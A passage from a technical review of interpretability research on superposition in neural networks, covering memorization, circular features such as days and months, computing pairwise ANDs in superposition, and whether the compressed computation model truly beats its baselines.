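The circle of months even survived in embeddings of moderate size when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season, which can put the months in order even if the months never appear together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths. These results make it likely that many shapes in real models come from the statistics of text. They don't show that a shortage of dimensions causes the shapes, because the proofs assume embeddings large enough to hold all the relevant statistics.

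### Common and rare features

Changing the frequency of a single feature distorted the pentagon in the 2022 model, and in text nearly every word has a different frequency.

In one Wikipedia network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as represented if a decoder could recover half of its variance. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and another 4,073 were in superposition but needed a nonlinear decoder. So although the paper's main finding is that interference can help, almost nine in ten of the represented words depended on a nonlinearity, as in the 2022 account.

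The arrangement of words also changed with network size. In small networks, the months and the first ten Roman numerals both had an ordered structure. As the number of dimensions increased, the more frequent months spread out until they were nearly at right angles to each other, while the Roman numerals kept their structure. A single network can therefore contain several of the solutions that the 2022 experiments found one at a time, and no single sparsity level describes it.

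### Small datasets

The 2022 networks received new random inputs throughout training. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the ReLU output model repeatedly on a fixed set of T examples. Each of the 10,000 features was active with probability 0.001, so an average example had ten active features. The network had only two hidden dimensions, which made it possible to plot everything.

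When the network was trained on few examples, the feature directions looked disordered. But the activations for the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, one for each example. The network was storing examples instead of features. By the same measure of dimensionality as before, each example had 2/T of a dimension.

This works because the features are so sparse that two examples with ten active features each share only 0.01 of a feature on average, so all the features of an example can point toward its corner. With 12 examples, neighboring corners are 30 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.87, while a corner's dot product with itself is 1. A bias of −0.87 removes the neighbor's signal and leaves 0.13 of the correct one, which larger weights can scale back up. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorize any number of examples this way if they shared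 no features.

With a large dataset, five features formed a pentagon and the network mostly ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate dataset sizes, neither the examples nor the features had a clear structure, and the loss on new data rose before falling again, a pattern known as double descent. This also occurred in networks with more than two dimensions, but strong weight decay removed it and longer training made it larger.

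Others have reproduced the transition, but its location is less certain. In the original runs, the disorderly range ran from about 700 to 5,000 examples. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose comments appear with the paper, found the same three stages, but his disorderly range ran from about 100 to 20,000. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, also found double descent with a tenth as many features, with other loss functions and with a ReLU added to the hidden layer.

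Jermyn then tested what sets the upper end of the range. Changing the weight decay did not move it, but changing p did. The networks began to store features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the dataset (Tp ≈ 10). At p = 0.001, that means about 10,000 examples, which lies between the two measured values. The rule was less exact in networks with more dimensions.

If something like this result holds for language models, a huge dataset doesn't guarantee that a network learns general features, because some features may still appear only a handful of times. Repetition also matters. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored that example in place of one of its five features.

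Henighan and colleagues chose settings that made memorization easy, including inputs rescaled to equal length, and described their results as very preliminary. Chris Olah, a co-author, made a first check on a network with 512 hidden units, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Nearly all the training images had a similar dimensionality, but for a few it was almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah was tempted to think that the network had memorized them, but considered the evidence far from conclusive.

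### Days, months and features with several dimensions

A circle of months raises a different problem for the toy model. The model gives each feature one direction, but "month" may be a single feature that needs two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of such features. A feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A position on a circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are never independent. Knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

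Allowing such features changes the superposition hypothesis only slightly. Activations are still a sum of many sparse features that overlap a little, but each feature now has its own small subspace instead of a single direction.

Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations using a few directions at a time from a large set. They grouped similar directions and looked for groups that were hard to break down into simpler parts. They found circles for days and months in both models, and for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They found few other interpretable examples, and could not tell whether few exist or the method missed them.

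They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved its activations to the position of another day on the circle and replaced everything else in the layer with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a prompt about that day. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the day problems and 10 of the month problems, so having the circles isn't enough for a model to calculate with them.

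Even a model that can do the calculation may not do it by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary numbers, and then converting 14 to February. This is compatible with the earlier intervention, which showed that later layers read the starting day or month from the circle but didn't show what they do with it next.

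Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the space between two days of the week is meaningful in a language model. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved activations along it in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's predictions hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The model was least sensitive to small changes at seven places, one for each day.

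Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation toward Sunday and "very late" shifts it toward Tuesday, which suggested a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

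These results suggest that the weekdays are closer to seven separate features arranged in a circle than to one circular feature. The Wikipedia networks contain the same kind of arrangement, since each month is a separate word with one direction. A circle in a language model is therefore weak evidence against the toy model's assumption. But weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues note that a continuous quantity such as color might behave differently. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the places a model uses.

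Some circles do represent quantities that a network uses in its calculations. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 2 = 1, using data in which no two numbers were correlated. The network still learned a circle, because it needed the sine and cosine of an angle to do the addition. It got 94 percent of its answers correct when only these values were kept, and 3 percent when they were removed. Because such a shape can appear without any superposition, its geometry alone is not enough to establish its cause.

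### What depended on the chosen data

Of the toy model's results, the regular shapes depended most on the data. They form when features are interchangeable, but features of text differ in how often they occur and which other features they occur with. The idea that interference is always harmful also came from assuming that features occur independently. *Spectral Superposition* makes a related distinction between incidental interference, which comes from having too few dimensions, and structural interference, which occurs between related features.

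When features are independent, chance also largely determines which ones overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares how ten small networks trained from different starting points arranged their features, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement. For 30 features in 10 dimensions, the score was 0.17 when the features were uncorrelated, 0.26 when they were correlated in pairs and 0.88 when the correlations covered all of them. Networks trained separately on realistic data may therefore agree on which features share directions, so a mixture that recurs across networks could still result from superposition.

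Networks trained on real word statistics still used superposition, and they still suppressed unwanted signals with a ReLU and a negative bias. Networks trained on small datasets also stored more items than they had dimensions, but the items were training examples. All of these networks only had to reconstruct their inputs, so their success with realistic data leaves open whether networks can also compute in superposition.

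## What does it mean to compute in superposition, and can networks learn to do it?

Most layers of a useful network have to compute something new, such as a feature that is active only when two other features are. Storing those two features for a later layer to read does not compute the third.

The logical AND is a simple example. If a and b are each 0 or 1, their AND is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer stores a and b perfectly, and a researcher looks for weights that give their AND as c + w₁a + w₂b. Whatever the weights, the results for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the results for (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the correct answers for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 1, while those for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to 0. At least one of the four results must therefore be wrong by 1/4 or more. A single ReLU neuron gets all four right:

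a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)

### More functions than neurons

The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues had fewer hidden neurons than functions to compute, but it had a ReLU on each output, so its nonlinear units outnumbered its functions. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier models either did almost no computation or kept part of it out of superposition. They proposed studying logical operations on sparse features instead.

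Researchers differed at first on what else to require. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) also required a layer's inputs and outputs to be in superposition. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a research post from 2025, adds that the computation should run over several layers. Later work settled on a simpler definition, under which a network computes in superposition if, on sparse inputs, it implements more nonlinear functions than it has nonlinear units. Both *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) and *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) use this definition, and the second describes a trained network that appears to meet it.

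Sparsity allows functions to share neurons. If most functions should return zero on any given input, the same neuron can be used for different functions on different inputs. Adler and Shavit note that without sparsity, a single layer that computed pairwise ANDs with even modest savings in neurons would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory.

To count the functions a network computes, we also need a standard for when it has computed one. Hänni and colleagues require a linear readout for each function, with an error below some small ε on every permitted input. A weaker standard would require only a threshold that separates the ones from the zeros. By that standard, the linear function ½a + ½b − ¼ would count as an AND, since it gives ¾ when both features are active and at most ¼ otherwise. Features that are barely separable can also be useless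 to later layers. Hänni and colleagues constructed two such features whose AND remains inseparable after another layer of ReLU neurons of any width.

### Computing every pairwise AND

In their main construction, a layer receives m features, each 0 or 1, with at most s of them active at once. (In the 2022 formulas, m was the number of dimensions.) The layer must compute the AND of every pair. For 100 features, a design with one neuron per pair needs 4,950 neurons.

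Hänni and colleagues instead give each of n neurons a random set of inputs. A neuron connects to any given input with a small probability q, always with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1:

output = ReLU(number of active connected inputs − 1)

The neuron stays at zero until at least two of its inputs are active. One reads the AND of two features by averaging all the neurons that connect to both.

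For example, suppose five neurons connect to both feature 3 and feature 17, and one of these five also connects to feature 42. The readout for "3 AND 17" then behaves as follows:

| Active features | Outputs of the five neurons | Average | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 17 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 42 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3, 17 and 42 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1 |

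The errors come from other active features that share neurons with the pair, and shrink as the average covers more neurons. With a million neurons and q = 0.01, about 100 neurons connect to any given pair, and about one of those also connects to any given third feature, so a third active feature typically shifts the average by 0.01. With 10,000 input features, such a layer would provide about 50 million ANDs.

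In the proof, q is log² m/√n, so an average of log⁴ m neurons connect to both features of a pair. For a fixed s, the error of the readout is then at most of order log⁴ m/√n. The logarithms act as a safety margin, because the bound has to cover every pair, including pairs that share unusually few neurons by chance. To keep the error below ε, the layer needs a number of neurons of order

n ∼ log⁸ m/ε²

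The number of pairs grows much faster, roughly as m²/2, so for large enough m the layer computes far more functions than it has neurons.

But "large enough" may be very large. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸ m, in base 2, is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1 and no constant factor, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs. A better design or a tighter proof might greatly reduce that number, but the theorem doesn't show what a network of practical size can do.

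These figures also apply to inputs in which each feature has its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer receives them with some interference. The paper's theorem for this case gives about √m/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithms, although its abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3). The exponent 2/3 also appears in a result on deep networks. To limit the growth of errors from layer to layer in these networks, Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with one that pushes the features back toward exact zeros and ones. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for deep networks is a sketch with draft supporting material.

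### A limit on sharing

Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds on the size of a network that computes in superposition. In their version of the task, a network must compute a particular ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs. The architecture is the same for every list, so different lists need different parameters.

The proof counts the possibilities. A list of m′ outputs has m′! possible orders, and it takes about m′ log m′ bits to specify one of them. For a million outputs, that is about 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds one bit, a square weight matrix needs about 4,300 rows and columns to hold them all. In general, the network needs at least on the order of

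m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons

The neuron bound assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter. Adler and Shavit also proved a version for networks that make some errors, and neither version depends on the activation function.

A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, whereas the number of sparse features that n dimensions can store grows exponentially with n. Doubling a layer's width can square the number of features it stores, but only about quadruples the number it can compute. So a network cannot compute with as many features as it can store. The bounds also limit how far engineers can shrink a network without losing some of its functions.

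The limit applies to an architecture that can handle any list, so a single fixed task may need fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues' construction doesn't contradict the limit, because "all pairs" is one fixed list and their neuron count leaves out the readout weights that distinguish one pair from another.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that nearly reaches the limit, with about √m′ log m′ neurons and no errors as long as few features are active. When each input affects only a few outputs, the design assigns each output a small set of neurons, called a channel, and sends both of that output's inputs there. For example, neurons 4 and 10 might both compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). Other outputs can also use neuron 4 or 10, as long as the channels overlap little.

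### Fitting many small networks into a large one

Other constructions pack whole networks, instead of single ANDs, into a larger one. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, T small networks with d neurons per layer share a large network with D neurons per layer, and at most z of them are active at once. The design copies each small network's neurons onto several neurons of the large network and averages the copies. In any layer, two small networks share at most one of the large network's neurons, which limits how much they can interfere with each other. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about D²/(z²d²) small networks fit. For D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 2, about 250,000 fit, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons. An earlier version, from 2024, miscalculated how errors build up over several layers. Signals from active networks leak into inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer,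 so the largest errors don't appear until the second layer. A toy model with a single computing layer therefore can't show whether training would suppress these errors.

*Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a design that has no error when exactly one small network is active. The design divides each layer into blocks, and the input includes labels for two of them. Large negative biases silence all the other blocks while the data move back and forth between these two. Each pair of blocks can have its own weights, so the number of small networks grows with the square of the number of blocks. Participants in the comments agreed that the setup has a weakness, because the input could carry a coded copy of the small network's weights and the large network could be a general-purpose emulator that stores none of the small networks.

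### Does training find these designs?

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them rather than some other solution. *Comp-In-Sup*, an index of research posts on the forum LessWrong, still describes the subfield as the study of "how (and if)" networks compute with features in superposition.

One result makes such solutions look easy to reach. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable before any training, so training could start from there. One reads the AND of two features by adding the activations of the neurons whose weights for both have the same sign, subtracting those of the others, and rescaling.

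However, the same result weakens a common kind of evidence that a network has learned a computation. A researcher who can read an AND from a trained network might have been able to read it before training too. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Sam Marks was able to read the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of concepts (true when exactly one of the two is present) from language models.

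Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for channels in the weights of trained networks. They trained small networks, most with one hidden layer, on logical formulas such as an OR of several ANDs, and classified each weight as positive, negative or zero. Inputs that belonged to the same AND had matching patterns of positive weights much more often than chance would produce. When the formulas became too large for the patterns to fit, accuracy broke down, and the networks did not seem to have another method.

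This is good evidence that training can find something like the designed mechanism. But most of these networks had a single output, the truth value of the whole formula, so unlike the constructions, they did not have to make the result of each AND available separately.

### A dense solution to the pairwise-AND task

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the task that Hänni and colleagues had analyzed. The standard network had 100 inputs, exactly three of them active at a time, and 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons. A linear readout had to produce the AND of every pair of inputs, 4,950 functions in all. Each input and output had its own coordinate, so only the hidden layer was too small to give each function its own neuron. The readout had about 10 million weights, so parameters were not scarce.

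With three active inputs, only three of the 4,950 ANDs are true, so a network that always output zero would be right on nearly all of them. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs contributed equally. Training also used weight decay.

The networks learned a substantial weight for every input to each neuron. Each neuron's weights took only two values, seemingly assigned at random, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. This solution is dense, because every neuron contributes to every output. The theoretical construction instead uses sparse connections, with weights of 1 or 0, and the 1s become rarer as the layer grows.

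For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, according to whether their weights for the two inputs are positive or negative. Newgas used a bias of 0.05 and ignored the other inputs to show how the readout combines the groups:

| Inputs | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both weights negative | Combined readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
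| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout averages the neurons within each group, adds the averages of the two groups whose weights agree in sign, subtracts those of the two whose weights differ, and multiplies the result by 4. This gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 for inputs 1 and 1, and 4 × (0.15 − 0.15) = 0 for inputs 1 and 0. Other active inputs add noise, which the averaging reduces. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the groups have roughly 560, 190, 190 and 60 members.

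Even with 4,950 hidden neurons, enough for a cleaner method with one neuron per pair, the trained network kept the dense solution and its errors. Newgas suggests that this is because weight decay favors many small weights over a few large ones, and because a dense readout can average over more neurons. By an approximate calculation, the variance of the error is of order s²/n for the dense readout and s/(√n log² m) for the sparse construction, so the dense solution is better when s is below about √n/log² m.

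That comparison holds only for very large layers. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the theory's connection probability, log² m/√n, is about 0.67 (using natural logarithms), so the theoretical design would hardly be sparse either. The theory's connections were chosen to make a proof work, and the proof doesn't imply that they give the lowest loss. The experiment shows that the theorem was a poor guide to the trained weights, but it doesn't contradict the theorem.

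It is also unclear how much the hidden layer had to learn. When Newgas froze its weights at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern, as the theorem about random layers suggests. The learned two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. With ten or more active inputs, some networks stopped computing ANDs and returned about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which requires no nonlinearity.

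### Recognizing names with six neurons or two

A small experiment from 2026 compared a hand-built design with what training produced on the same task. The network had to decide whether a first name and a last name, taken from a list of eight famous athletes, belonged to the same athlete. Using one neuron per athlete would take eight neurons.

The hand-built network has six neurons. Each neuron covers four of the athletes, and it outputs 1 if the first name and the last name both belong to athletes it covers. Each athlete has a different set of three neurons. The network accepts a pair of names if the six outputs add up to more than 2.5. Peyton Manning's neurons are 1, 3 and 5, so "Peyton Manning" gives a total of 3 and the network accepts the pair. Babe Ruth's neurons are 1, 2 and 3, so only neurons 1 and 3 cover both names in "Peyton Ruth". The total is 2, and the network rejects the pair.

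This design works because the neurons form three opposite pairs, each splitting the eight athletes into two groups of four. Two names of the same athlete fall on the same side of all three splits, while names of different athletes fall on opposite sides of at least one. Doubling the number of athletes requires one more split, which takes two neurons, so 64 athletes would need 12 neurons.

The researchers then trained a network with six neurons, expecting it to have little room for any solution other than the hand-built one. A couple of its neurons did work that way, giving evidence for valid pairs. Others worked in twos and gave evidence against invalid pairs, which the researchers had not anticipated.

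These neurons give each first name a number and the matching last name its negative. For example, "Peyton" might be 2 and "Manning" −2, with "Babe" at 1 and "Ruth" at −1. One neuron computes ReLU(sum) and the other ReLU(−sum), and any activity counts against the pair:

| Pair | Sum | ReLU(sum) | ReLU(−sum) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | valid |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | invalid |

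Two neurons are enough for a list of any length, provided that no name appears in more than one valid pair and the network can distinguish the numbers precisely enough. The researchers also got training to produce this solution by itself in a network with two neurons. It did so reliably when they chose suitable starting values, and otherwise needed extra help to avoid getting stuck in worse solutions. (These neurons used a variant of ReLU that lets a little of each negative value through.)

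The cancelling solution involves no superposition. Every valid pair sums to zero, so the two neurons retain no information about which athlete the network has recognized. The voting design retains this information because each athlete activates a different set of three neurons. The researchers suspect that networks vote when later layers need the person's identity, but they have not yet found a trained network that uses only this method.

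The original task required only a single yes-or-no output, which made the shortcut possible. A researcher who saw six neurons recognize eight pairs, and knew that a voting design existed, could easily have concluded that the network was using it. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the mistake, because voting and cancelling both classify every pair correctly. Braun and colleagues' compressed computation model has a separate output for each function, which rules out this shortcut but not all others.

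## When does beating a simple baseline show that a network is computing?

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the compressed computation model to test a method for splitting a network's weights into parts. They wanted a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, and believed they had one because its loss was lower than that of a simple solution that computes only half the functions. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have lowered the loss.

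### The network and its task

The input has 100 features. Each is zero with probability 0.99 and otherwise lies anywhere between −1 and 1, so p is 0.01. On average one feature is active, but 37 percent of inputs have none and 26 percent have two or more. The target for each feature is

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

For example, an input of 0.5 should give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and an input of −0.5 should give −0.5 + 0 = −0.5.

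The network first assigns each feature a fixed random direction of length 1 in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds its results to it. The network then reads each output by taking the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction. The whole calculation is

output = W_U W_E x + W_U W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x)

W_E contains the random directions, and W_U is its transpose. Training changes only W_in and W_out, the neurons' input and output weights.

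The first term is the residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons. If the directions were exactly at right angles, this term would equal x, and the neurons would only have to supply the 100 ReLUs. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles, but two of them typically have a dot product of about 0.03 or −0.03, so each output also receives a little of every other active input.

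Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the simple solution at that width. In a narrower stream, the directions overlap more (the typical dot product is 0.1 in 100 dimensions), and the network did worse. This is a reasonable way to find a working example, but it weakens the win as evidence, because they would not have chosen a width at which the network lost. The network had the same 50 neurons and the same 100 functions at every width, yet whether it won depended on the width, which hinted that the neurons alone didn't explain the win.

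### The score to beat

Suppose the neurons do nothing and the network returns only x. Its error on each output is ReLU(xᵢ). An active feature is negative half the time, which causes no error. The other half, it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its square averages 1/3. The squared error for an active feature therefore averages ½ × 1/3 = 1/6. Because a feature is active with probability p, the mean squared error is p/6, and dividing by p gives a per-feature loss of 1/6, or 0.167.

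A single neuron can compute ReLU(xᵢ) exactly if it reads only feature i. With 50 neurons, the network can do this for 50 features and ignore the rest. This is the naive baseline, and its per-feature loss is halfway between 0 and 1/6:

½ × 0 + ½ × 1/6 = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833

Both figures assume that the residual connection returns x exactly.

The most obvious way of sharing neurons does not lower the loss. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and adds half of the result to each of the two outputs. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, it adds 0.4 to both outputs, when it should add 0.8 to the first and nothing to the second. The two squared errors add up to 0.32, half of the 0.64 that would result from adding nothing to either output. When only one feature is active at a time, the loss is again 1/12. So a network could share every neuron and treat all features alike, and still do no better than one that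 ignores half of them.

### What the trained network did

The trained network reached a per-feature loss of about 0.06, more than a quarter below the naive baseline. It also seemed to perform about equally well on every feature. When Braun and colleagues set one input to 1 and the rest to 0, the matching output was about 1.6 instead of 2. The residual connection supplies 1 of this, so the neurons supplied about 0.6 instead of 1. The curves of output against input were similar for all 100 features, and each looked roughly like a ReLU with too shallow a slope.

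Braun and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the squared error. If the response is 0.6 of the correct height for every positive input, the shortfall adds 0.4² × 1/6, or about 0.027, to the loss per feature. The total loss is 0.06, so about 0.033 comes from other errors, such as unwanted signals in the outputs of inactive features. Larger output weights would reduce the shortfall but would also amplify those signals, and the total loss would rise.

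The weights also suggested that features shared neurons. For each neuron and feature, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly the feature's input affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects the feature's output. A neuron that computes only one feature has a large product for that feature and zero for the others. In the trained network, several neurons contributed to each feature, and those neurons also contributed to other features.

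They therefore described the network as computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. They did not call this "computation in superposition", because that should depend on the inputs being sparse, and they suspected that their network's solutions depended on sparsity less than expected. To avoid confusion, they called it "compressed computation". Their experiments on the role of sparsity were more complicated than they had anticipated and did not settle the question, and they left the distinction to later work.

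### Two solutions that looked like one

Within months, Jai Bhagat, Sara Molas-Medina, Giorgi Giglemiani and Stefan Heimersheim, who had also worked on the original model, published *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* as a research post in June 2025, followed by a paper a year later. They trained networks at many feature probabilities, giving each network 10,000 batches with at least one active feature so that those with sparse data did not get less training.

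They then scored each network across the whole range of feature probabilities, including those it had not been trained on. This revealed two kinds of solution:

| | Trained at p of about 0.05 or less | Trained at p of about 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the features | Similar for all 100 | Accurate for about half, weak for the rest |
| Use of neurons | Several per feature, which together supply about 70 percent of the correct response | One for each feature in the accurate half |
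| Where it beats the naive baseline | On sparse inputs | On dense inputs |

Previously, each network had been tested only at the probability it was trained on, so a network trained on sparse inputs was never scored on dense ones. The networks' solution changed with the training probability, but their scores, plotted together, beat the baseline nearly everywhere and looked like those of a single solution that sparsity hardly affected. Bhagat and colleagues say that this accounts for the suspicion in the original paper.

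Elhage and colleagues had already warned that losses at different levels of sparsity measure different tasks. Dividing by p corrects for the most obvious difference, that rare features cause errors less often, but not for features being active together. With 100 features, an average of one is active at p = 0.01 and 20 are active at p = 0.2, so a network that shares neurons between features has far more interference at p = 0.2. The safe comparison is between different networks on the same inputs, which scoring each network across the range of sparsity levels made possible.

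### A constant that beats the baseline

The networks trained on dense inputs beat the naive baseline even though they computed only about half of the functions. Bhagat and colleagues suspected that these networks were adding a constant to the outputs of the features they ignored.

The best constant to return for the ReLU of an ignored feature is the average of the target, as with the dropped features in the 2022 networks. A feature is active and positive with probability p/2, and its value is then ½ on average, so the best constant is p/4. The naive baseline returns 0 instead.

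The gain follows from the definitions by a short calculation that is not in either paper. Guessing the average reduces the mean squared error by the square of the average, here p²/16. For an ignored feature, the per-feature loss falls from 1/6 to 1/6 − p/16. Only half of the features are ignored, so for the whole network

loss with the best constant = 1/12 − p/32

| Feature probability p | Naive baseline | With the best constant |
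|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0833 | 0.0830 |
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0802 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0771 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0677 |
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0521 |

At p = 0.5, adding the same number to 50 outputs lowers the loss by 19 percent without computing a single additional function.

These networks have no biases, so they must build the constant from their neurons, much as the 2022 networks replaced a missing bias by averaging over many features. At p = 0.5, the outputs of 50 neurons that compute one feature each add up to 6.25 on average. If every neuron also has an output weight of 0.02 to each ignored feature, each ignored feature receives about 0.125, which is p/4. The sum varies between inputs, so this substitute is somewhat worse than a true constant. At p = 0.01 it hardly works, because all 50 neurons output zero on 78 percent of inputs.

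To test their suspicion, Bhagat and colleagues wrote the weights of such a network by hand. It computes half of the features exactly and has one other parameter, the output weight to the ignored features, which they tuned for each p. On dense inputs, this network matched or beat the trained ones. At p = 0.1 or below, they found no value of that weight that improved on the naive baseline.

They ran this test with clean targets, which are just ReLU(x), and did not repeat it with the original model's targets. For clean targets, the result explains the success on dense inputs. The trained networks had learned to guess using a constant offset. The naive baseline had no offset, so beating it looked like computation. But an offset can't explain the original result. At p = 0.01, even the best possible constant lowers the loss by less than half a percent, whereas the trained network's loss was 28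 percent below the baseline.

### What makes a baseline fair

A low loss is evidence for a mechanism only to the extent that a network without the mechanism could not have achieved it. Beating a baseline that is easy to calculate will rarely show this.

The baseline should be the best solution that lacks the claimed mechanism. If the claim is that a network computes more than 50 functions, the baseline should be the best network that computes 50 or fewer, whatever else it does. The naive baseline and the version with an offset both compute 50 or fewer, but the offset version is better on dense inputs, so the naive baseline was the wrong one to use there.

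A win over every known baseline is provisional, because nobody can be sure of having found the best one. A tie with a baseline that lacks the mechanism has a lasting effect, because the network's loss no longer supports the claim that it has the mechanism. The network may still have it, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Searching for better baselines is at least practical in a toy model. The offset network has a single number to tune, and anyone can calculate roughly what it should gain.

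Both networks also have to be scored on the same inputs and the same target. The comparison between the trained network and 1/12 did not quite meet this condition, since 1/12 assumes a perfect residual connection and the trained network had an imperfect one. This mismatch put the trained network at a disadvantage. The overlap between directions adds errors that the naive solution doesn't correct, so the naive solution's loss on the actual task would have been above 1/12.

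Scoring the two on the same target is not enough if only one of them can exploit it. A target often contains more than the function the researcher has in mind, and the baseline should be free to use all of it. Even ReLU has a part that requires no computation in the relevant sense, because

ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|

A network that returned ½x in place of ReLU(x) would be off by ½|x|, and the square of this error averages 1/12 for an active feature. So if the residual connection could multiply every input by 1.5, a network with no neurons would match the naive baseline, which has 50. Braun and colleagues fixed the connection's strength at 1, which rules this out. But the example shows how much of a nonlinear target a linear shortcut can supply, and how easily a baseline that omits the shortcut could make a trained network look better than it is.

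A researcher can also deal with this problem by removing everything but the intended function from the target. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* does so by dropping the residual connection. It argues that any substantial improvement over the naive baseline must then come from superposition. An offset can still produce a small improvement.

Finally, the network should beat the baseline across the inputs that matter to the claim. Computation in superposition is supposed to work on sparse inputs, so the claim isn't weakened by the fact that networks trained on sparse inputs did worse on dense ones. It would be weakened if a network won at the exact probability it was trained on but lost at half that value. An average can also hide failures on particular features. The naive baseline, for example, has no error on half the features and an error of 1/6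 on the other half. Networks and baselines therefore need to be scored at a range of sparsity levels and on each feature separately.

Shi and colleagues conclude from the dispute that researchers who compare losses also need to check the network's mechanism. The check was easy for the networks trained on dense inputs, because their responses showed that they handled only half of the features well. The responses and weights of the networks trained on sparse inputs seemed to support the claim. But the example of the neuron shared by two features shows that a network can spread its work evenly without any gain, so the sharing alone could not explain why the loss was lower.

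The original result, on sparse inputs, meets most of these conditions. The advantage was far too large for an offset to explain, the mismatch in the targets worked against the network, and the solution performed well over a range of low probabilities and treated its features alike. But nobody had tested whether a baseline that used everything in the target could do as well. The neurons had to produce 100 ReLUs and also correct for the overlap between the random directions, which mixed the inputs. Doing either could lower the loss, and the naive baseline addressed only the ReLUs.

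## How did the training labels make the network look better than it was?

Braun and colleagues used random directions that overlap slightly, which mixed the inputs together. The training labels, or targets, did not reflect this mixing, so the neurons had to correct it as well as compute the ReLUs. The low loss turned out to come from the correction.

### The second term in the target

The residual connection multiplies the input by W_U W_E, a table of the dot products between the features' directions. The whole network should output x + ReLU(x). Subtracting what the residual connection already supplies leaves the neurons' share:

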